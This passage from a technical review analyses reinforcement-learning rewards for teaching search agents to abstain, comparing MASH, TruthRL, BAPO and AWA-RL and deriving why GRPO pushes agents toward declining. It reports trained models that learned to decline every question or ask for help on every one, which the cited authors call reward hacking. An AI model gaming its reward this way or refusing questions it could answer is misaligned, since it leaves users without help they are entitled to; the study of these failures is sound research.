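| MASH with OTC | 59.8% | 1.00 | 55.4% | 1.14 | 46.0% | 1.60 |
| MASH with exponential decay | 54.4% | 0.65 | 53.8% | 1.07 | 44.3% | 1.53 |
| MASH with OTC-Strict | 56.4% | 0.64 | 53.3% | 1.10 | 46.2% | 1.64 |

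On Natural Questions, only the harsher penalties got the model to answer many questions without searching. With the OTC penalty, it searched once on practically every question, with or without the warm start. On about 11% of the test questions, the base model was always right from memory, and an unneeded search on those limits the reward to 0.90. An ideal agent would have answered at least these without searching, so the mild penalty evidently gave GRPO too weak a signal. With OTC-Strict, the model answered 36% of questions from memory. It was right on 57.4% of those and on 55.8% of the questions where it searched once, which suggests that it mostly relied on memory where its memory was reliable.

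OTC-Strict made 36 fewer searches per 100 questions than MASH with OTC, but it also gave 3.4 fewer right answers. That is a larger loss for each search saved than in the SAAS results, and it is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth less than about ten searches.

The improvement on HotpotQA came from the warm start, which raised accuracy from 44.8% to 55.4% with the same OTC penalty. The model without it searched exactly once on 80% of questions and almost never twice, whereas the warm-started model searched at least twice on 35%. Switching to OTC-Strict lowered accuracy by two points and barely changed the number of searches. MASH nearly matched Search-R1 on HotpotQA with about a third of the searches, although Search-R1 had no warm start and might have improved with one.

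### Results without a search engine

Without the search engine, only the answers from memory remain. On Natural Questions, the OTC-Strict model attempts 36.4% of the questions and gets 57.4% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 20.9%.

Gul and colleagues compared this with methods that teach abstention explicitly. Most of these methods require an estimate of which questions the model can answer, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and set the cutoff at 10% correct. Honesty fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct answer to questions above the cutoff and "I abstain" to the rest. A "multisample" version repeats each question with a mix of the two responses, in proportions that reflect how often the model was right. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. Each pair contained the correct answer and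 an abstention, and the cutoff determined which was preferred.

| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy | Precision | HotpotQA: accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH with OTC-Strict | 20.9% | 57.4% | 17.3% | 59.9% |
| DPO | 22.3% | 56.2% | 19.9% | 53.1% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 21.7% | 43.3% | 20.7% | 34.2% |
| Honesty fine-tuning, multisample | 14.7% | 54.8% | 12.9% | 53.8% |
| Prompt with five examples | 23.4% | 42.5% | 14.7% | 31.5% |

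With a wrong-answer penalty of 1, MASH scores 5.4 per 100 questions on Natural Questions and DPO scores 4.9. On HotpotQA, the scores are 5.7 and 2.3. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because its cutoff trains it to answer questions that it gets right only one time in ten. A higher cutoff would probably have made it more precise. DPO was also better at separating questions the base model never got right from those it always got right. On HotpotQA, DPO declined 86% of the first group and 12% of the second, while MASH declined 91% and 31%.

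Other models gave mixed results on HotpotQA. With Qwen2.5-7B, MASH had a precision of 60.7% and DPO 48.3%. With Qwen3-4B, MASH had 53.6% and DPO 60.8%, and DPO also scored better at a penalty of 1. MASH is thus roughly as good as DPO at abstaining, and unlike DPO it also produces a working search agent. It needs far more computing, at about 100 GPU-hours per run, whereas the longest honesty fine-tuning run took four to five hours.

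Gul and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. On all three question sets, the model was abstaining on every question within 25 training steps.

### How well search requests track knowledge

Independent evidence indicates that models have the information a method like MASH needs. In an experiment reported in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), six models first attempted tasks without tools, to establish which tasks needed one. A simple classifier then predicted this from each model's internal activity before the model had written anything. It ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89–96% of the time. Some models did not act on this information, a failure that training with a search penalty could correct.

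The trained MASH model closes only part of this gap. The proof predicts that a model will switch sharply from searching to answering from memory once its accuracy reaches some level, but the OTC-Strict model changed gradually. On Natural Questions, it requested a search for 51% of the questions that the base model got right half the time. That is about midway between its search rates for questions the base model never got right and questions it always got right.

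A model can also learn to rely on cues that have little to do with its knowledge. Gul and colleagues took the OTC-Strict model trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions come from templates, and tested it on Natural Questions. It declined 40% of the questions that the base model never got right and 40% of those that the base model always got right, so its search requests didn't indicate what it knew. The researchers suspect that it had learned shortcuts specific to its training set. The model trained on HotpotQA transferred much better, declining 80% of the first group and 28% of the second.

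Commercial models show a similar dependence on wording. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked five models 200 questions about news from after their training and 200 about familiar facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the familiar ones. This difference may overstate their self-knowledge, because 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with only one of the 200 familiar questions. On a scale from −1 to 1 for searching successfully when necessary, the two models scored 0.83–0.85 on news questions with such a clue and 0.57–0.58 on those without. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the others, so the absence of a search request was no sign that this model was confident.

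### How abstention depends on the search engine

Research on classifiers that can pass a case to someone else distinguishes two problems. In the first, passing carries a constant penalty c, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) explains that the classifier should answer only when its confidence exceeds 1 − c. In the second, the case goes to particular experts, and the best rule is to follow whoever is most likely to be right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) proves this for several experts at once. MASH trains the model on the second problem, with the search engine as the expert, and then treats the model's decisions as if they came from the first.

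As a result, the quality of the search engine during training affects what the model does when it cannot search. Suppose the model answers a question correctly from memory 35% of the time, and each search halves the reward for a correct answer. If searching leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.30, below the 0.35 for answering from memory, so the model should answer. If a better search engine raises that rate to 90%, the expected reward for searching is 0.45, so the model should request a search even though it knows no less than before. Without a search engine, that request becomes an abstention.

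A poor search engine lowers the standard for answering. This may partly explain why the OTC-Strict model had a precision of only 32.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where even with search fewer than half its answers were right. With a wrong-answer penalty of 1, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

A perfect search engine causes a worse problem in practice. Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the correct answer. Whatever the penalty, every run ended with the model asking for help on every question, and it settled at one request per question within about 20 steps. The best policy would still have answered known questions from memory, but asking was reliable and easy to discover. They point out that this setup amounts to a three-valued reward. With a discount of 0.5, for example, a right answer from memory earns 1, a request 0.5 and a wrong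 answer 0. This is the 1, 0 and −1 scheme on a different scale, and training collapsed under both. With a real search engine, requests often fail and earn nothing, so the model has a reason to try answering from memory. A designer who improves the search engine during training may therefore lose the abstentions, unless the training method also explores better.

### After a failed search

MASH trains the model to judge whether its memory is good enough to answer a question, but not whether its search results are. After a failed search, the model therefore has the same incentive to invent an answer as one trained with a correctness-only reward.

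Extending the trick by allowing one search and treating a request for another as an abstention would fail in the cases that matter most. On question C, after one failed search, guessing from memory is worth 0.05 and searching again about 0.03, so the best policy is to guess. The less likely the evidence is to exist, the less reason the agent has to make the request that would count as declining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead gives the agent a separate final output, "not enough information", which a designer can reward directly.

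## Fixed penalties for errors and fixed rewards for declining

The simplest way to reward declining is to use the same three values on every question, one each for a right answer, a wrong answer and declining. An ideal agent would then answer whenever its chance of being right was above the answering threshold. Real models have followed such rewards fairly well when they only had to choose between answering and declining, but some learned to decline everything when they also had to learn to search.

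### An early version on knowledge graphs

*Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) used a three-valued reward for agents that search a knowledge graph, a network in which named relations link people, places and things. For example, to find the capital of France when the direct link is missing, the agent starts at France and follows up to three links, perhaps through the president and the city where he lives. One of the two graphs was a sample of the data behind Amazon's Alexa assistant. On 15.6% of the questions for that graph, the agent could not reach the answer in the permitted number of steps.

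Godin and colleagues let the agent decline by linking every entity in the graph to an extra "no answer" node. The agent earned 10 for a right answer, 0 for ending at "no answer" and −0.1 for a wrong answer. They also tried a warm start, in which the agent first learned from example paths that a program had found by searching the graph.

| Training | Public graph: accuracy | Precision | Declined | Alexa graph: accuracy | Precision | Declined |
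|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 24.8% | 24.8% | 0% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 23.5% | 40.1% | 41.5% | 15.6% | 38.9% | 59.8% |
| Three-valued reward after a warm start | 27.4% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 18.7% | 34.5% | 46.0% |

The agent declined many questions and lost very few right answers. On the public graph, it declined 41.5% of questions and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which suggests that it would have got only about 3% of the declined questions right. Such a low rate fits the reward, since with a penalty of 0.1 for a wrong answer and a reward of 10 for a right one, the agent gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above about 1%.

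The values needed careful tuning. When Godin and colleagues kept the penalty at 0.1 and lowered the reward for a right answer to 1.25, the agent answered only about 20% of questions. With a reward of 0.625, it answered almost none, although the threshold for answering was still only 14%. They also report that an agent learns to decline every time if declining earns as much as a right answer.

### TruthRL

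In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A larger language model judged whether each answer was right. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of questions answered right minus the percentage answered wrong, so declining every question scores 0.

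In the runs "with retrieval", a program used the question itself as the query and put the resulting passages in the prompt. The models did not search and only decided whether to answer.

Each cell in the table shows accuracy, the share of wrong answers and the truthfulness score, averaged over the four test sets. The two-valued reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

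| Model | Passages supplied | Untrained | Two-valued reward | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 32.1 / 53.1 / −20.9 | 36.7 / 63.3 / −26.7 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 37.7 / 54.1 / −16.4 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 4.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 22.7 / 61.4 / −38.7 | 28.6 / 70.6 / −42.0 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 38.6 / 46.5 / −7.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / −2.3 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 23.1 |

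With passages, the three-valued reward gave Llama 7.8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the two-valued reward, but 28.9 fewer wrong ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the only benefit was that the model mostly stopped answering. It was right on 15.0% of questions and wrong on 15.9%, so declining every question would have scored slightly better.

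Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. These results are for Llama on CRAG with passages, and the accuracy, precision and threshold are calculated from the published figures.

| Reward for declining | Answering threshold | Accuracy | Wrong | Declined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74.5% |
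| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76.2% |

The model responded roughly as the threshold formula predicts. When the reward for declining rose from 0 to 0.5, the model declined another 9.7% of questions. Right answers fell by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.6, so about 63% of the answers it gave up had been right. An ideal agent would have given up answers with a 50–75% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues chose 0 because it gave the best truthfulness score, but that score assigns right answers, abstentions and wrong answers the same values as the reward with 0 does, so the comparison favored 0.

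The program that checks the answers also matters more once wrong answers carry a penalty. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a rule-based check, the trained model answered no CRAG question correctly, got 3.6% wrong and declined the rest. They offer this as evidence that training needs a good judge. For example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a strict checker rejects 40% of its right answers because of their wording. Only 42% of its answers then earn +1, which is below the 50% threshold, so the model does better by declining. Many search agents are trained with exact match, which also rejects right answers because of their wording.

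### Search agents that decline everything

*To Answer or to Abstain*, from City University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, tested fixed rewards on agents that do their own searching. These rewards were a baseline for the paper's main proposal, AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning), in which the reward for declining varies by question.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question. The agent searched the usual 2018 copy of Wikipedia, received five passages per query and could take up to 20 turns. The 5,000 training questions came from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and the tests also used HotpotQA. Before training, the team removed questions that the model got right in every trial rollout or wrong in every one.

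Some runs started directly from the instruction-tuned model, which the team calls training from scratch. Others first trained the model on 5,000 successful search transcripts from a larger model (a warm start). The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

From scratch, even a tiny reward for declining ruined the agent.

| Abstention reward, from scratch | Accuracy | Declined |
|---|---|---|
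| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 92.1% |

An agent that declines every question earns only the abstention reward of 0.05 per question. The agent in the first row would have earned 0.49 under the same values, so training settled on a policy that earns about a tenth of the reward the same model could have reached.

After the warm start, the agent no longer collapsed. The last two columns compare each agent's average reward with what the agent trained at 0 would have earned under the same values, both calculated from the published rates.

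| Abstention reward, after a warm start | Accuracy | Declined | Precision | Average reward | Reward of the agent trained at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% | 0.536 | 0.554 |
| 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% | 0.604 | 0.557 |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% | 0.691 | 0.559 |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% | 0.779 | 0.562 |

The results in the middle of the table are better than the paper suggests when it describes a rigid trade-off, in which precision improves with a severe loss of accuracy. Under a wrong-answer penalty of 1, which is equivalent to an abstention reward of 0.5, the agents trained with abstention rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 score 28 and 30 per 100 questions, compared with 12 for the agent trained with a reward of 0.

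The results look worse at the ends of the table, where the agent declined too often when the reward for declining was low and not often enough when it was high. With a reward of 0.2, an ideal agent would decline only when it had less than a 20% chance of being right. The trained agent declined another 22.7% of questions and lost 6.4 points of accuracy, so it would probably have got about 28% of those questions right. It earned slightly less under this reward than the agent that had never been rewarded for declining. With a reward of 0.8, an ideal agent would answer only when it had at least an 80% chance of being right, but only 74.7% of the trained agent's answers were right. Declining every question would have earned 0.80, a little more than the agent's 0.779.

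The same reward for declining also produced very different behavior on different question sets. With a reward of 0.2, the agent declined 40.0% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions but only 19.5% of MuSiQue questions, and it got fewer than half of its MuSiQue answers right. MuSiQue is much harder, since the agent trained with a reward of 0 answered 39.2% of its questions correctly, compared with 59.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Perhaps failed searches are easier to recognize on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions follow templates.

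Liu and colleagues report a milder case from their tests of BAPO, in which they gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a fixed reward of 0.5 for every "I don't know". The model declined 53.1% of questions, with an accuracy of 30.6% and a precision of 62.4%. The same model trained only for correctness had an accuracy of 45.1% and never declined. Liu and colleagues call the result reward hacking, meaning that the model earned reward without doing what the designer wanted.

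The model seems to be doing roughly what the reward specifies. With a reward of 0.5 for declining, the agent should decline unless it is at least 50% sure, and this model was right less than half the time. Under the equivalent penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores 14 points per 100 questions, while the model trained only for correctness scores −10. If losing a third of the right answers is too much, the designer should choose a smaller reward for declining.

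It is less clear why this agent kept answering, since it too trained without a warm start and its reward for declining was ten times the 0.05 that ruined the AWA-RL agent. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit, so a failed attempt loses less reward compared with declining. They did not test this explanation.

### Why declining wins early in training

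The papers on both methods describe declining as a shortcut. A refusal is one short output that always earns its reward. To answer a multi-hop question correctly, the agent must write a good query, find the relevant fact in the passages, write a second query based on it and combine the results. An agent that completes each of these four steps 60% of the time answers correctly on about 13% of attempts. Training could raise that figure a great deal, but only if the agent keeps trying to answer.

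GRPO's comparison within a group makes this worse. Training raises the probability of declining when an abstention's reward is above the group's mean. Suppose a group has R right answers, W wrong ones and some abstentions. With rewards of 1, −λ and 0, the mean is below 0 when R is less than λW, which is the same as

R/(R + W) < λ/(1 + λ)

The left-hand side is the share of attempts in this group that succeeded, and the right-hand side is the answering threshold. GRPO therefore applies the correct rule, but based on the agent's present ability, so early in training it pushes the agent to decline questions that the agent could soon have learned to answer.

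*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in models that answer without searching and calls it the abstention trap. Among groups of rollouts from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that mixed abstentions with other outputs, most contained only abstentions and wrong answers. In such a group, declining has the highest reward if it earns even slightly more than a wrong answer.

If this account is right, models that begin with fewer successes should end up declining more under the same reward. Two of the studies used rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and their results closely fit this prediction. The "before" column gives precision before training.

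| Model and questions | Study | Precision before | Declined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG with passages | Wei and colleagues | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with passages | Wei and colleagues | 53% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG without passages | Wei and colleagues | 47% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | Gao and colleagues | 41% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG without passages | Wei and colleagues | 39% | 66% |
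| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | Gao and colleagues | 34% | 83% |

The 3-billion-parameter model that Gul and colleagues trained with this reward, also without search, declined 100% of the time. Even an ideal agent would decline more often on questions it finds harder, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the models declined too much. The results with search are stronger evidence, because the same model could learn to answer half of the questions in that setting when declining earned nothing.

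Once an agent almost always declines, it has little chance of recovering. Suppose it declines 99% of the time and is right in a quarter of its other attempts. Only about 4% of groups of 16 rollouts then contain a right answer. In about 85% of groups, all 16 rollouts decline, so every advantage is 0. The remaining 11% contain only declines and wrong answers, which push the agent to decline even more.

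A warm start changes the initial mix of outcomes in reinforcement learning. In the experiments with fixed abstention rewards, the model answered 53.0% of test questions correctly and declined none after the warm start, before any reinforcement learning. Most groups would therefore have contained some right answers when the reward for declining first took effect.

### How GRPO cancels the penalty

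Yang and colleagues prove that, with standard GRPO, making the penalty for wrong answers very small doesn't prevent the collapse in the groups where it matters most.

Take a group of G rollouts in which k decline and earn 0, and the other G − k answer wrongly and earn −λ. The mean reward is −λ(G − k)/G. An abstention is therefore λ(G − k)/G above the mean, and a wrong answer is λk/G below it. The standard deviation is

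λ√(k(G − k))/G

Since λ multiplies both this number and the distances from the mean, GRPO's division cancels it, leaving

- √((G − k)/k) as the advantage of each abstention
- −√(k/(G − k)) as the advantage of each wrong answer

If one of ten rollouts declines and the other nine are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of √9, or +3, and each wrong answer gets −0.33. When the penalty λ is 0.1, the rewards have a mean of −0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.03. When λ is 10, these become −9 and 3, but the advantages stay the same.

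The formula also shows that the push is strongest when abstentions are rare, so a model that almost never declines can change quickly. The same cancellation applies to a reward for declining when wrong answers earn 0. AWA-RL's training code also standardizes this part of the reward within each group, which would help explain why rewards of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 all ruined the agent trained from scratch.

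The penalty still matters in groups that also contain right answers, but the weight those groups get is a problem. The next table shows the advantage of a single abstention in a group of ten when λ is 0.1, with and without the division.

| The other nine rollouts | Standard GRPO | Mean subtracted, no division |
|---|---|---|
| 9 wrong | +3.00 | +0.09 |
| 1 right, 8 wrong | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| 5 right, 4 wrong | −0.85 | −0.46 |

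Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As a result, one group of failures encourages declining more than three groups with five right answers each discourage it. Without the division, one group with five right answers outweighs five groups of failures.

When Yang and colleagues trained with standard GRPO and λ = 0.1, the agent was declining 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps, even though the answering threshold at that penalty is only 9%. They fix this by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO also does. The advantages then stay proportional to λ, so a small penalty has a small effect.

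They tested this by training agents with four penalties and no warm start.

| λ | Answering threshold | Deleted-evidence questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 40.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 42.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 44.9% |

Accuracy on the unaltered corpus fell from 24.7% to 20.9% as the penalty increased. The agent declined often even at λ = 0 because these runs also gave a reward of 1 for declining when the evidence had been deleted. The penalty had a clearer effect after a warm start. In otherwise identical runs, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increased abstention on deleted-evidence questions from 20.6% to 39.6%, and precision on seven ordinary question sets from 42.3% to 48.4%.

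Removing the division makes small penalties usable, but large penalties still encourage the agent to decline early. With λ = 1 and no division, the three abstentions in the table of advantages would get +0.90, +0.70 and −0.10. Training would now encourage declining even in the group with one right answer, and it would take nine groups with five right answers to offset one group of failures. Godin and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older method that does not standardize rewards separately for each question, and found that their agents still stopped answering when the penalty was too large relative to the reward. The highest penalty that Yang and colleagues report is 0.2, far below the 4 that an 80% threshold requires.

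## Setting the reward for declining question by question

An ideal agent needs only one reward for declining, because how sure it should be before answering depends on the harm a wrong answer would do, not on how hard the question is. During training, however, a fixed reward can teach an agent to decline questions it hasn't yet learned to answer, so BAPO and AWA-RL give a larger reward for declining questions that the agent seems unable to answer.

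### BAPO: paying only when every rollout fails

In Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization (BAPO), Liu and colleagues sample eight rollouts on each question. If any rollout is correct, declining earns 0. If none is correct, the method treats the question as beyond the agent's knowledge boundary, and each "I don't know" earns 0.5.

In an invented example, a model produces eight rollouts for the question "Where was the director of *Winds of the Pampas* born?" Two decline, five answer "Shanghai" and one answers "Buenos Aires". If both cities are wrong, and a wrong answer earns 0 while declining earns 0.5, the rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.217. The table compares this group with two variations.

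| Group of eight | Advantage of each abstention | Each wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 decline, 6 wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | none |
| The same, with the reward for declining turned off | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2 decline, 5 wrong, 1 right | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

A single right answer turns a strong push toward declining into a push away from it.

The size of BAPO's reward for declining, 0.5, hardly matters. BAPO gives the reward only in groups without a right answer, and Yang and colleagues proved that GRPO cancels its size there. A reward of 0.05 would produce the same advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The size does matter if some rollouts are badly formatted, since those earn −1. How often the reward applies controls the agent's behavior.

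The success rate below which training favors declining depends on how often the agent already declines. Suppose two of the eight rollouts decline and each of the other six is right with probability p. Averaged over the possible outcomes, training favors declining when p is below about 22%. If six rollouts decline and two attempt an answer, this threshold rises to 35%, because two attempts are less likely than six to include a right answer. An agent that declines more often therefore needs a higher success rate before training favors answering. This feedback may be why the group rule alone still led to too many abstentions when Liu and colleagues first tried it on a 3-billion-parameter model.

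The result of the test also depends on the number of rollouts. An agent that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, but only an 8% chance of failing 24 times in a row. *REIN* (2026), which trains models with a similar group test, accordingly describes the boundary as an estimate that depends on the current model, the group size and the sampling settings.

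### When BAPO turns the reward off

Liu and colleagues added two controls that turn off the reward for declining, one based on the training stage and the other on the individual question.

Early in training, the reward for declining is off unless abstentions fall below 5% of all rollouts. This lets the agent focus on learning to search while keeping a few abstentions for later training to reinforce. The reward turns on once the validation score has not improved for about five steps. From then on, the program also samples up to two more sets of rollouts for any group that contains neither a right answer nor an abstention.

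In the 14-billion-parameter run, the average correctness reward rose from 0.3 to 0.5 over the first 60 steps, while the abstention rate fell from 20% to 5%. After the reward for declining took effect, the abstention rate rose to over 25%.

The 5% floor was essential. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter agent had stopped declining questions altogether by the time the reward began, so there were no declined questions to reward and it never declined again.

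The per-question control turns off the reward for declining when the eight rollouts in a group give four or more different final answers. The invented group above has three, counting "I don't know", so declining earns 0.5. If the six wrong rollouts had named six different cities, declining would have earned nothing.

Liu and colleagues reason that an agent whose answers vary is still exploring and should not settle on declining too soon. But they also treat consistency as a sign of confidence, and by that measure an agent that names six different cities has very little idea of the answer. The control therefore rewards declining when the agent repeats the same mistake, but not when it seems least sure.

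The extra rollouts are meant to test more thoroughly whether a question is beyond the agent. But a group that already contains an abstention doesn't get them, so they can't reveal that the abstention was premature.

### What counts as a correct rollout

BAPO's published formula rewards declining only if every correctness reward in the group is 0 or less. The correctness reward is a character-level F1 score, so even a wrong answer almost always scores above 0 because it shares some letters with the correct one.

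For the question about *Winds of the Pampas*, the reference answer is "Italian", which is odd because the question asks for a place. The wrong answer "Shanghai, China" has 13 letters and "Italian" has 7, and they share five: two i's, two a's and an n. If the program ignores order, spaces and capitals, F1 is 2 × 5 ÷ (13 + 7) = 0.5, so this wrong answer would earn as much as declining is supposed to. "I don't know" would score 0.375, which would prevent it from earning the reward for declining.

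As written, the formula would almost never reward declining. But the reward for declining rose during training, so the program must have used some other test for correctness, perhaps F1 on whole words or a minimum score. Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies one. The choice matters for reproducing the method, because a stricter test leaves more groups without a right answer and so encourages more declining.

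### What BAPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained their agents on 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter BAPO agent with one trained the same way but only for correctness. The second agent never declined. The abstention rates can be calculated from the other figures.

| Question set | Correctness-only: accuracy | BAPO: accuracy | Precision | Declined |
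|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 58.0% | 66.6% | 13% |
| MuSiQue | 29.5% | 29.5% | 38.8% | 24% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.5% | 57.0% | 64.1% | 11% |
| Bamboogle | 57.6% | 57.6% | 61.5% | 6% |

Over all 725 questions, the BAPO agent gave nine fewer right answers and about 95 fewer wrong ones. This is a net gain unless a wrong answer does less than a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. The agent also declined most often on MuSiQue, the hardest set. Results were similar at other model sizes. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 44.8% and precision reached 52.9%. At 14 billion, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 54.0% and precision reached 65.7%.

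Liu and colleagues tested the controls on the 3-billion-parameter model. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the score per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Training | Accuracy | Precision | Declined | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0% | −10 |
| BAPO | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% | 6 |
| Without the control for individual questions | 43.3% | 52.0% | 20.4% | 7 |
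| Without either control | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 11 |
| Fixed reward of 0.5 for declining | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% | 14 |

Removing both of BAPO's controls doubled the abstention rate and lowered accuracy by seven points. Whether that makes the agent worse depends on how much wrong answers harm the user. With a wrong-answer penalty of 1, every version that declined more than BAPO scored higher. BAPO scores higher than the version without controls only when the penalty is below about 0.6, so its controls, which preserve accuracy, suit a user for whom wrong answers do modest harm.

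The control for individual questions made little difference, and all of that difference could be due to chance. The run that stopped abstaining because it had no 5% floor was nearly identical to correctness-only training, but its accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 45.1% for correctness-only training. If similar runs can differ by four points, a difference of 1.5 points is weak evidence of an effect.

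#### Did it decline the right questions?

To check whether each BAPO agent declined the right questions, Liu and colleagues calculated the percentage of its declined questions that the correctness-only agent failed. Those percentages mean little without the correctness-only agent's error rate on all questions, because declining at random would give that same rate on average.

| Model size | Declined questions that the correctness-only agent failed | Its error rate on all questions |
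|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| 7 billion | 76.7% | 48.4% |
| 14 billion | 76.7% | 43.4% |

The abstentions were clearly better than random, and the gap grew from 20 points to 33 as the models got larger. The gap may be wider than the table shows, because Liu and colleagues judged failure on the best of five attempts, which presumably means a question counted as failed only if all five were wrong. By that measure, the correctness-only agent's failure rate on all questions would be lower than its ordinary error rate. Still, the correctness-only agent could answer about a quarter of the questions that BAPO declined.

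### AWA-RL: a reward based on past success

AWA-RL, the method proposed in *To Answer or to Abstain*, replaces BAPO's all-or-nothing test with a sliding scale. Before training the agent to abstain, the team runs a version that doesn't abstain on every training question and records p, the share of attempts that succeed. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns

1 − p^γ

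before a correction described below. The program treats any p below 0.05 as 0.05. The exponent γ, which the team calls the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lower values reduce the reward for declining and so encourage the agent to try.

| Success rate p | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
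| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Break-even p | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.245 | 0.19 |

The last row gives the success rate at which attempting and declining have the same expected reward. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of p, so the two rewards are equal when p = 1 − p^γ.

The paper instead treats p^γ as the expected reward of an attempt and compares it with 1 − p^γ. At γ = 0.2, this would put the break-even point at 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. That is below the 0.05 floor, so the agent should never decline, but it declined about a fifth of the test questions. Raising p to a power changes the reward for declining, not the chance that an attempt succeeds.

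#### The correction for the whole batch

AWA-RL also has a target for how often the agent declines, equal to the average of 1 − p^γ over the questions in a training batch. If the agent declines more often than that, the reward for declining falls on every question, reaching −1 when every rollout declines. If the agent declines less often, the reward rises, reaching 1 when no rollout declines. To keep the reward from changing abruptly, the program averages the difference between the actual and target rates over recent steps and rounds it.

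The effect is large. The next table assumes a target of 20% and γ = 0.2, and follows a question with p = 0.25.

| Share of rollouts that decline | Reward for declining this question | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 20% (on target) | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| 40% | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 0 |

The reward for declining more than doubles when the agent declines half as often as it should, and falls below the reward for a wrong answer when the agent declines twice as often as it should. This correction therefore influences the agent at least as much as the question's difficulty does.

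The target can conflict with the reward it corrects. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. Before the correction, declining earns 0.40 and an attempt earns 0.60 on average, so the agent should always answer. But the target is for it to decline 40% of the time. The correction would raise the reward for declining until it matched the reward for an attempt, which happens when about 27% of rollouts decline.

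### What AWA-RL achieved

The team tested six values of γ with the same model and question sets it had used to test fixed rewards. The γ = 0 row repeats the results from the runs with no reward for declining.

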